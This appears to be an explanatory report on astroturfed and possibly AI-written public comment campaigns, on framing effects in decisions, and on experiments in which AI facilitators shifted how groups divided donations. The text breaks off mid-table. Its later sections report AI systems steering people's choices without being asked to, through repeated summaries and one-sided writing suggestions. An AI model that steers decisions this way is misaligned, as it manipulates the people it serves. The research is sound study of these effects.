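Automated votes are hard to identify, but an upper limit on their number may be enough to confirm the result. If an option wins by 5,200 to 4,800, more than 400 of its votes would have to be automated for the other option to be the real winner, so the result stands if a reliable estimate puts the number at 100. This reasoning requires a tally and a fixed rule for turning it into a decision, and a government agency that invites public comments usually has neither.

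## What did floods of AI-written comments change in public decisions?

Nobody has shown that a flood of fake or AI-written comments changed a public decision. In the best-documented case, a Southern California air-quality board rejected limits on gas heaters in June 2025 after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. It is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. They could have changed the result only by affecting how board members voted, and the members were also under pressure from several other sides.

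### The vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent about two years working on two rules to cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides, Rule 1111 for furnaces and Rule 1121 for water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for zero-emission heaters, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent by 2036, with a surcharge on gas heaters sold beyond the targets. People could still have bought gas heaters (Legal Planet, *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?*, 2025). The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

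Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against the rules and hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for sending officials large numbers of messages from the public. Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview, gives the campaign's account. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its database. The district amended the rules halfway through, so the company ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. Even if every email was genuine, only about 4 percent of the people approached responded, or fewer if some wrote twice.

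On 6 June, the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee. Klink said in the interview that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference".

### Who sent the emails?

Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the named senders and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. The district said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies.

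If those five people were a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They probably weren't a random sample, because people who discover a letter they never wrote may be more eager to reply than people who wrote one. Some may also have forgotten clicking a link months earlier. The staff contacted enough people. If they had picked the 172 at random and all had answered truthfully, the margin of error would have been about eight points.

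Klink described the messages as "real emails from real voters". He later told the *Los Angeles Times* that the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board, but he did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules, though this does not establish that Sempra paid for the campaign.

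CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers AI tools to clients. Futurism reports that the company advertises an AI message generator that randomises its wording. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted the campaign's personalised messages with the form letters that other platforms send. AI makes such messages easy to produce, but a program that shuffles stock sentences could also produce them, so varied wording doesn't show whether the campaign used AI.

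In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" is fake grassroots support.) Nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote, in about March.

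An investigation might find out how many senders gave permission, but that alone would not show whether forgery changed the vote. If 60 percent of the emails were forged, the same proportion as among the five replies, the board would still have received 8,000 genuine ones, while its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments.

### What could the emails have changed?

In the two-input model, whether the campaign worked by the belief route depends on whose views V describes. If V is the board members' views, an email that convinces a member that the rules are too expensive works by that route. If V is the views of the 17 million residents, the board and its inbox are part of the procedure, and a forged email misrepresents a resident's view without changing it. The campaign could have both convinced board members and misrepresented residents, and it may also have persuaded some of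 the half a million residents it approached.

For the board members, there are at least four possibilities:

| Possible effect of the emails | What changes for the board member | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| They persuade the member that the rules are bad | The member's view of the rules | The member's private view shifts after reading them |
| They make opposition look more common | A second-order belief, about what residents want | The member's estimate of opposition rises, then falls on learning that many emails are forged |
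| They give the member cover | The political cost of voting no | The member had already decided, but cites the emails in public |
| They crowd out other voices | What the member reads or hears | Records show that staff or members left supporters' letters unread |

The second and third are hard to tell apart, because in both cases a member would cite public opposition to explain the vote. Telling members privately that many of the emails were forged would help distinguish them. Members who had relied on the emails to judge public opinion might reconsider, while those who wanted an excuse for their vote would have no reason to, at least until the public also found out. If the board votes on the rules again, the publicity since 2025 will provide a rough version of this test, but the rules, the membership and the politics may have changed by then.

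The members' explanations fit several of these possibilities. Legal Planet quotes Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, as saying that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" over the rules. He may have formed that impression from the emails, conversations, or both. Patricia Lock Dawson, another opponent, wanted to leave the matter to the market, which is an objection to the policy itself. In Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), Manuel Perez cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses. He also mentioned the electrical grid and the lack of support from local city councils, so he had some information about local opinion from outside his inbox.

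There is less sign that the flood crowded out other comments. More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting, including many supporters of the rules. The comment letters that South Coast AQMD posted online include long submissions from environmental groups, though its batches of letters from individuals contain more than 850 against the rules and 24 in favour. But the posted letters are only a small part of what arrived. *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, a press release reprinted by CleanTechnica, mentions thousands of supportive comments. Staff may have had less time for those while they dealt with the flood, but showing this would require evidence from their records.

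The evidence in *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, doesn't fully support its title. Unnamed agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, because it was so unusual to receive that many. The number of emails is a good reason to think board members noticed them, but not that any member voted differently.

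### Might the board have voted the same way anyway?

The emails decided the outcome only if at least two of the seven members who voted no would otherwise have voted yes, assuming the same 12 members voted. Clevinger said his side "won by one vote", but if one of the seven had switched, the vote would have tied 6 to 6, which normally defeats a proposal.

All seven had other reasons to vote no. Klink's statement to the *Los Angeles Times* lists almost 40 local governments, a Democratic candidate for governor, and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had spent months calling the rules a ban. Bill Essayli, the US attorney for the region, had threatened a legal challenge, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

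Comparing members who received many emails with members who received few could mislead, because campaigns choose their targets. Klink concentrated on Riverside and San Bernardino counties, where developers were building new homes and many local officials already opposed the rules. Six of the seven members who voted no represented places outside Los Angeles County. A separate form letter in the files of South Coast AQMD (2025), with 127 names attached, was addressed to all seven members who voted no but only two of the five who voted yes. Its organisers may have skipped the members they had no hope of winning over. If so, letters received would correlate strongly with votes against the rules even if the letters had no effect.

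The best evidence would be a private record of how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived. Without one, we can say only that the flood was large enough to influence a close vote and that other pressures could have produced the same result without it.

### Other floods of comments

People were forging comments on a large scale before today's language models existed. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 20 million, which *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) attributes largely to bots. Some used the names of dead people, or of living people who had not agreed, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018). The commission then repealed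 the rules, as it had proposed before the comments arrived, so the outcome gives no sign that the flood changed its mind.

Federal law also gives agencies less reason to respond to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies should consider the substance of each distinct argument, so a million copies of one argument should count no more than a single copy. But Marcum and Paine also warn that a high total can hide the few comments with useful information. Useful comments can therefore be crowded out even at an agency that ignores the total.

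More recent cases mostly involve energy:

- **North Carolina.** CiviClick sent emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, who said they had not sent anything, according to Takemura.
- **Ohio.** Officials have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that state regulators have done little about comments from people who did not authorise them or do not exist.
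- **San Francisco Bay Area.** An advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI and sent at least 85 letters about a plan to phase out gas water heaters. Some of the named senders denied writing. The air district's staff later recommended a one-year delay, as reported by Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*.

A federal plan for retirement accounts attracted similar comments in 2026. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg examination of nearly 12,000 supportive comments, some in dead people's names.

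The Bay Area case comes closest to a visible effect, because staff recommended a delay after the letters asked for more study of the costs. It also involved far fewer letters than the Southern California campaign. If a proposal normally attracts little attention, a few dozen letters may be enough to make officials think residents are worried. But the timing alone does not show that the letters caused the recommendation, and a staff recommendation is not a final decision.

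#### A million comments from one form

A flaw in regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies collect comments, allowed people to inflate the comment count without writing extra comments. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people or organisations the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total it displayed. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal. The total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

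The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, for example. In October the site still displayed 496,606 for that proposal, although the agency had posted only 164,654.

Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules to see if others had used the flaw. For most rules, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft, which received 656,575 comments but had four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated this total, but they could think of no other explanation. A gap is not always suspicious, since agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency may post one letter to represent thousands of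 identical ones.

An inflated total separates the effect of numbers from other effects better than a flood of emails does, because it adds no arguments that could persuade an official that a rule was too expensive and no messages that could bury other people's letters. It could influence a decision only by making public interest look greater than it was or by giving officials an excuse. An experimenter could isolate the effect of numbers in a similar way by showing officials in a simulated decision the same letters with different totals.

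### Do these cases amount to capture?

An institution is captured when a narrow interest's influence leads it to repeatedly serve that interest instead of its purpose. The usual example is an agency that favours the industry it regulates. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), count regulation as captured only if it consistently or repeatedly departs from the public interest in the industry's favour, so losing one vote to a well-funded campaign does not qualify. They also require that the industry intend this result and act to bring it about.

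The law professor Wendy Wagner described a different mechanism in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She defines "information capture" as using excessive information, and the effort of dealing with it, to gain control over an agency's decisions. Agencies have to consider the comments they receive and may have to defend their response in court, so a company with many experts can burden an agency by submitting more technical material than it can easily handle. Groups with less money cannot keep up and may stop taking part, which leaves the agency dealing mainly with the company.

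On the available evidence, the Southern California case does not meet either definition. It involved one decision, nobody has established who paid, and according to the sponsored interview, the district had not lost a regulatory fight in nearly a decade. The many emails made fairly simple points about cost, and opposing groups remained active until the vote. In the net neutrality case, the commission could set aside millions of repetitive comments without analysing each one. Showing that industry had captured the commission would require evidence about its decisions over many years, which the comments cannot provide. Inflating a total on regulations.gov gives an agency no extra information to process, and the accounts from Ohio and North Carolina do not identify a decision that the messages changed.

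The Bay Area case has more of the features of information capture. The air district regulates Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and Green reports that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the quarter when the Council was campaigning against the heater rules. The Council also wanted the district to do more demanding economic studies for future rules. Such studies could make each rule take longer to prepare and give opponents more material to dispute, which is roughly how information capture works. But better studies could also improve the rules, and the Council did not say what Chevron's money was for. A one-year delay to one rule is also not enough evidence to conclude that the district was captured.

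### What can identity checks do?

Forgery and the use of AI are separate problems. A person can forge a letter without AI, and a resident with a sincere opinion can ask AI to write their own. Opponents of the Southern California rules could use a template, *SCAQMD Sample Opposition Letter*, by filling in their name and a brief description. Signing a template doesn't make someone a fake person, and neither does using a chatbot.

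| How the comment came about | Did the named person agree to send it? | Could an identity check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A resident writes it alone | Yes | No |
| A resident has AI write it | Yes | No |
| A misleading campaign persuades a resident to sign | Yes | No |
| A firm uses a resident's name without asking | No | Yes |
| A firm invents a resident or uses a dead person's name | No | Yes |

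How well a check works depends on what it requires. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes experts who suggest asking for a ZIP code, which is easy and does little harm to privacy. But a firm with a voter database already has those ZIP codes. A confirmation message sent to each person would be harder to defeat, provided the agency got the contact details from somewhere other than the comment. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and a requirement to verify that each sender is human. More demanding checks may discourage people who worry about their data or have little time.

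Identity checks cannot address persuasion. A resident who wrongly believes the district plans to ban gas heaters will pass the check, and their letter will accurately report their view. Officials would have to correct the claim, as the district's staff tried to do with a "Myth vs. Facts" presentation at the start of the June meeting.

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a California bill, SB 1159, in February 2026. As introduced, it would make clear that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. Planning Magazine describes it as allowing agencies to ignore AI-generated feedback. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI, this bill also would not have applied to the 20,000 emails, including any that were forged.

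Genuine comments also become harder to interpret when they take no effort to send. Cabaldon points out that officials have relied on the effort of commenting as a sign of how much people care. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to send a person's objection to every housing project under review. The people behind those objections are real, but an official who assumes each one came from an angry neighbour will form a false second-order belief, overestimating how strongly people feel.

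The number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion even when every sender is genuine. If each of the 20,000 emails had come from a different resident, the senders would have made up about 0.12 percent of the district's population. The City of Santa Ana, which opposed the rules, complained in a draft resolution that only 0.1 percent of the region's people had taken part in the process. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would have estimated the share opposed to within about three percentage points, regardless of how many emails the board received. It would also have included people persuaded by a misleading campaign, so the district would have needed to ask respondents what they thought the rules required.

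## Does framing change minds or change the procedure?

Framing means presenting the same facts or options in a different way that changes the choice people make. It can work by changing their views or through the procedure that produces the outcome. Wording changes people's views when it tells them something new or makes them care more about one consideration. A ballot that favours the first name on the list can change the result without changing what voters think of the candidates. The two are hard to tell apart when people had no settled preference before reading the question. A survey is little help then, because the wording of its questions also frames the choice.

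### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

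| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds that nobody is: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that 600 do: chosen by 78% |

Both versions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 of the 600 leaves 400 to die. A committee of five people picked at random from the first group would have voted for the certain option about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a committee from the second group.

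The result violates the principle of invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), apply it to any two descriptions that the person choosing would, on reflection, regard as the same problem. They also report that 18 percent of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients survive each treatment, compared with 44 percent when they read how many die. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

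In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose that saving x lives feels worth √x. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option looks better. If people count deaths as losses instead, 400 certain deaths feel like −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The wording sets the reference point, which is 600 deaths when the options describe lives saved and no deaths when they describe people dying.

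Splitting a decision in two can have a similar effect. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Combined, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options that most people rejected would have given the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better in both cases. When another group of 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better combination. A committee that votes separately on the parts of a plan could likewise approve a package that every member would reject as a whole.

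### New information, or no settled preference?

Part of the effect may be an ordinary change of belief. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem. The usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions gave the good outcomes, the bad ones or both. But incomplete descriptions do not explain all of it. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026), a replication with 1,697 people, still found an effect among the 477 who chose between fully described options.

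*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that a speaker's choice of words can also be evidence. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Sher, participants were more likely to describe a research team by its successes if the team was strong. A patient who hears that 85 percent of people survive a treatment, rather than that 15 percent die, can therefore reasonably infer that it works better than the alternatives. But if the speaker would have said "85 percent survive" no matter how the alternatives compared, the patient may end up with a false belief even though the statement was true.

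This explanation does not fit the disease problem well. Both programmes are described in the same frame, and it is unclear why describing outcomes as lives saved should make the certain programme seem better. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many people have incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither rank one option above the other nor consider the two exactly equal. For example, somebody might value a hat at between $10 and $20. They have no preference between the hat and $14, and they still have none if the offer rises to $15. If people have no preference between the two disease programmes, they aren't making a mistake when they choose differently under different wordings.

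The two-input model, O = F(V, P), assumes that everyone's views (V) exist before the group votes, so it does not easily accommodate incomplete preferences. If a voter has no view, the ballot wording, which is part of the procedure (P), helps produce one. If the wording displaces a view the voter already had, it changes V. The same ballot wording can therefore affect the outcome through the procedure for one voter and through a change in belief for another.

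### Emphasis, order and defaults

People also use "framing" for three practices that do not involve equivalent descriptions.

**Emphasis** means stressing one consideration among several. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a reporter can present as a question of free speech or of public safety. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) reported that 85 percent of people favoured allowing a hate group to hold a rally when the question stressed free speech, and 45 percent did when it stressed the risk of violence. In a separate experiment using television news reports on a Klan rally, the framing changed how important viewers thought public order was. Viewers did not need to learn any new fact about the rally, but giving more weight to public order changes what they prefer, so emphasis usually works by the belief route.

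Emphasis has less effect when people hear the other side. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, small effects when frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) found that frames in a heated Swiss referendum on immigration strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, whichever side the frames supported. An AI assistant's emphasis may therefore matter most when the question is unfamiliar and the user consults nobody else.

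The order of options affects which ones people notice first. Unlike the order of votes on an agenda, the order of names on a ballot does not eliminate any option before the final choice. California sets ballot order by a random draw of letters and rotates it between districts, which let Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) estimate the effect of being listed first. In general elections between 1978 and 2002, they found no detectable effect for major-party candidates, but in nonpartisan races being listed first increased a candidate's vote share by about three percentage points.

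The difference suggests that voters rely on order when they have no party label to guide them. Some may have no preference between the candidates, and others may stop reading before they reach one they would have liked better. Either way, voters who pick the first name know whom they are voting for, unlike those who voted for Buchanan by mistake on the butterfly ballot. Rotating the names spreads the advantage of being listed first among the candidates without changing any voter's mind.

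**Defaults** are the options that take effect if people do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82 percent did. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed to donate. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) reproduced the default effect in a preregistered study, *Defaults versus framing*.

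The answers from the group without a default suggest that many people whose default was not donating would have agreed to donate if they'd had to decide, and that this default caused most of the difference. Effort explains little of this, because changing the answer took one click. Some people may have read the default as a recommendation, which would be a change of belief.

Effort matters more in group decisions. Suppose the committee of five, which favours A by 3 to 2, receives an email saying that B will go ahead unless three members object by Friday. All three A supporters must object to stop B. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so in time, B goes ahead 49 percent of the time, although A would have won an ordinary vote.

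### Tests that could classify a case

An evaluator could use four tests to find out which route a framing effect took.

| Test | Result that suggests the belief route | Result that suggests the procedure route |
|---|---|---|
| Show the person both versions | They keep different answers and say what the wording told them | They settle on one answer, or say they had no preference |
| Remove the frame and ask again later | The new view remains | The earlier view returns |
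| Ask a related question | That answer shifts too | Only the framed choice shifts |
| Reverse the default or the order | The choice stays the same | The choice follows the default or the order |

#### Showing both versions

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the disease effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. The conflict puzzled respondents, who still wanted the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, but also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to an optical illusion, which does not go away when people know about it.

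Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people felt this way, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. In their own experiment, participants read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. The share choosing the certain option was 71 percent when the problem mentioned lives saved and 55 percent when it mentioned deaths, and about 20 percent of people changed their choice between versions. The 16-point gap is much smaller than the original 50 points, perhaps because people noticed that the versions were similar and tried to be consistent. But the comparison is loose, partly because the researchers counted only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question.

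The people who switched tended to think that giving different answers was reasonable. They rated it 1.3 on average on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), compared with 0.1 among those who hadn't switched. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, in which between 47 and 69 percent of people who showed the effect said afterwards that they should treat both versions the same.

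*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) found more regret in an experiment on lotteries. Many participants said they wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice, and revised choices that broke them. The two experiments tested different rules, so they don't directly conflict. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that people will reject a choice once they see how the wording affected it.

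#### Removing the frame

A view that lasts after the frame is gone is fairly good evidence of belief change, though other things may have helped sustain it. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, studied opinions about health care policy over time. When participants could choose what to read, they kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. In most earlier experiments, where the researchers chose the material, framed opinions tended to fade. An assistant that frames an issue first may therefore have a lasting influence on users who then choose their own reading.

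A framing effect that fades could have come from a change of mind or a change in the procedure. Someone who worried about public order only while reading the question at that moment still preferred to ban the rally.

#### Asking a related question

The most direct way to find out whether wording taught people something is to ask them what they believe. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. People rated it leaner when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat", so the wording affected their beliefs about the product. A similar test for emphasis could ask people who had read about public order at a rally whether a city should permit a noisy street march. If their answers didn't shift, the frame might have affected only the choice about the rally, but they might also see the march as a different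 kind of case.

#### Reversing the default

If people choose A when A is the default and B when B is, the default probably determined the choice, but they might have followed it because they took it as advice. To rule this out, an evaluator could tell participants that a coin toss had set the default, so they would know it wasn't a recommendation. Any remaining effect would have to come from something else, such as inattention. An evaluator could test wording the same way, by telling people that a computer had picked one of two equivalent descriptions at random.

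#### When the tests disagree

The tests can produce different results for the same case. A person who becomes an organ donor by default may stay one for years, which looks like a lasting change, but might have stayed off the register just as long under the opposite default. The reversal test is the better guide here, because a lasting registration doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting opinion. In the disease problem, people who stand by both answers might have learned something from the wording or might have no settled preference. The evaluator would have to ask further questions to tell which.

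Research on a related problem suggests that such conflicts could be common. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used more than 74,000 decisions to compare three methods for identifying choices that people could improve by their own standards. The three methods disagreed about people's reluctance to take small gambles. Checks of participants' understanding gave no reason to treat this caution as a mistake. Comparisons with similar tasks that involved no risk suggested that the caution was a mistake, while participants' reported confidence suggested that the people who were not cautious were making the mistake. An evaluator who used only one method could therefore reach a firm conclusion that another method would reverse.

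### AI systems as framers and as deciders

An AI assistant that drafts a ballot or a briefing chooses the wording, order and defaults. The "sneaking" category in DarkBench covers summaries that change the meaning of a text, but changing "400 will die" to "200 will be saved" does not necessarily change the meaning.

Suggested text can also affect opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant, based on the now outdated GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. A suggestion that the user can accept with a keystroke works somewhat like a default, but the effect on survey answers suggests that people's beliefs changed too.

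Presentation can also affect the decisions AI systems make. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT compared answers from two models, changing the order of the answers was enough to make the weaker model win on 66 of 80 questions. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) found that outside comments that added no facts could lead AI decision models to make wrong decisions.

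Wang and colleagues define a change of decision as legitimate only if it results from a change in the facts made by a source with the authority to make it, and they call every other change manipulation. This definition doesn't depend on what a model believes, so it is practical for software that applies a fixed rule to a fixed record. It is too strict for most human groups. If a committee changed its decision because a resident pointed out an arithmetic mistake in a staff report, that would count as manipulation, because the resident had no authority over the facts and had not added any.

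An evaluator can give each wording to a fresh copy of the same AI decision system, so that one wording doesn't influence the response to the other. This is harder with people, because someone who has read that 200 people will be saved may still have that in mind when they read that 400 will die.

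## Do AI systems steer decisions when they run part of the process?

An AI system that runs part of a discussion may shift what the group decides even if nobody asked it to favour an option. The best evidence is an experiment in which AI facilitators changed how people divided real donations, by up to 5.5 percentage points for one charity. In two other experiments, the groups' task had a correct answer. One facilitator had no detectable effect on the groups' choices, and the other made correct decisions more common. AI systems can also draft a group's joint statement or vote on someone's behalf, but there is less evidence about how this affects decisions.

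### Nine charities and $7,200

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 between nine charities. Each group held three rounds, with three of the charities in each. In every round, members privately divided that round's budget, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. They did not have to settle on a joint division, but the researchers told them that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the final donations.

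The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models that acted as facilitators under the same short instructions. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems, such as agreeing too early, and often responded with questions.

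Neither of these facilitators significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median agreement score after the first round's discussion was already 91 out of 100.

The facilitators did seem to affect where the money went. On average, the share of a round's budget that people gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Among the other charities, some shares rose and others fell. In the first experiment, people who talked with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unfacilitated groups did. This evidence is weaker because the first experiment had no unfacilitated rounds, so the comparison groups came from the second.

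Parisi and colleagues had not planned to compare individual charities. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, so about one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which are hard to explain by the number of comparisons. But the two results are not independent, because both use the same unfacilitated rounds as a baseline. If people in those rounds happened to be unusually generous to this charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. People who have just talked to each other also tend to give similar answers, so a standard significance test that treats those answers as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

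The effect on the actual donations was probably small. The published totals do not separate rounds with and without a facilitator, but they allow a rough estimate. Each charity came up in one of a group's three rounds, so a loss of 5.5 points of a round's budget is about 1.8 points of the group's total. The facilitators would have cost the Global Fund for Women about $65, averaging over the three kinds of round and ignoring the extra weight for agreement. The charity received $712 of the $6,281 that the second experiment paid out.

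After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating divisions that participants had proposed. If one person suggests giving a charity 5 percent and the facilitator includes this in a summary, an unusual proposal starts to look like a serious option, and others may move their own figures towards it. The shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation. Using a facilitator that summarised people's reasons but left out their numbers would test it directly.

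### Did the facilitator change minds or the discussion?

The lower share came from individuals' private allocations, but this doesn't show that the facilitators changed anyone's beliefs. Members had a reason to submit allocations that differed from their own preferences, because agreement increased the group's influence. Someone who thought a charity deserved 60 percent might give it 30 percent to match the other two members, without changing their opinion of the charity.

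There are at least three ways the facilitator could have lowered the charity's share:

- It persuaded people that the charity deserved less.
- Its summaries made one member's proposal look like the group's position, which changed a second-order belief.
- It changed what people said to each other, for instance by taking up time in which somebody would have defended the charity.

The third explanation is plausible in a five-minute chat. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per round, while the three people together wrote 128. People sent about 14 messages per round with either facilitator, compared with 15 without one. These explanations can overlap, since people cannot be persuaded by a point that nobody makes. The allocations people made before the discussion show how far each person moved but not why. To find out, the researchers could have asked people privately how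 much they valued each charity and what they thought the others wanted, without letting the answers affect the donations.

The extra weight for agreement creates a second path from the facilitator to the donations. Suppose only two groups take part. Members of the first give a charity 10 percent on average and have an agreement score of 100. Members of the second give it 40 percent on average, but with a score of only 50. Weighted by agreement, the charity receives 20 percent of the money:

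(100 × 10 + 50 × 40) / 150 = 20

If a facilitator then brings the second group into full agreement at its average of 40 percent, its score rises to 100 and the charity receives 25 percent, even though neither group's average allocation has changed.

This path cannot explain the 5.5-point difference, because that is a difference in average allocations before weighting. It could have made the effect on the donations larger or smaller. Overall agreement did not change significantly, so any such change was probably small, unless the facilitators increased agreement mainly in groups with unusual allocations.

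Participants who compared their three rounds at the end preferred having a facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. But straight after each round, they had rated how heard they felt at 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. The number of messages each member sent was also about as unequal with a facilitator as without. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". An organiser who judged the facilitators only by participants' final preferences would have had no reason to check how the money was allocated.

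### Groups with a right answer

The charity experiment cannot show whether the facilitators made decisions better or worse, because nobody can say what share the Global Fund for Women should have received. Other researchers use a "hidden profile" task, in which one option is best but group members can identify it only by sharing what each of them knows.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran such a task with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group's five members had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Taken together, the 30 facts about the cities favoured Eldoron, which scored 6 (good facts minus bad ones) to Myloria's 2, but each member saw a selection that made Myloria look best. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, some had a sixth person as facilitator,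 and some had GPT-4o, an older model, as a facilitator that posted every 90 seconds. Neither the human nor the AI facilitators received any facts about the cities.

| Condition | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
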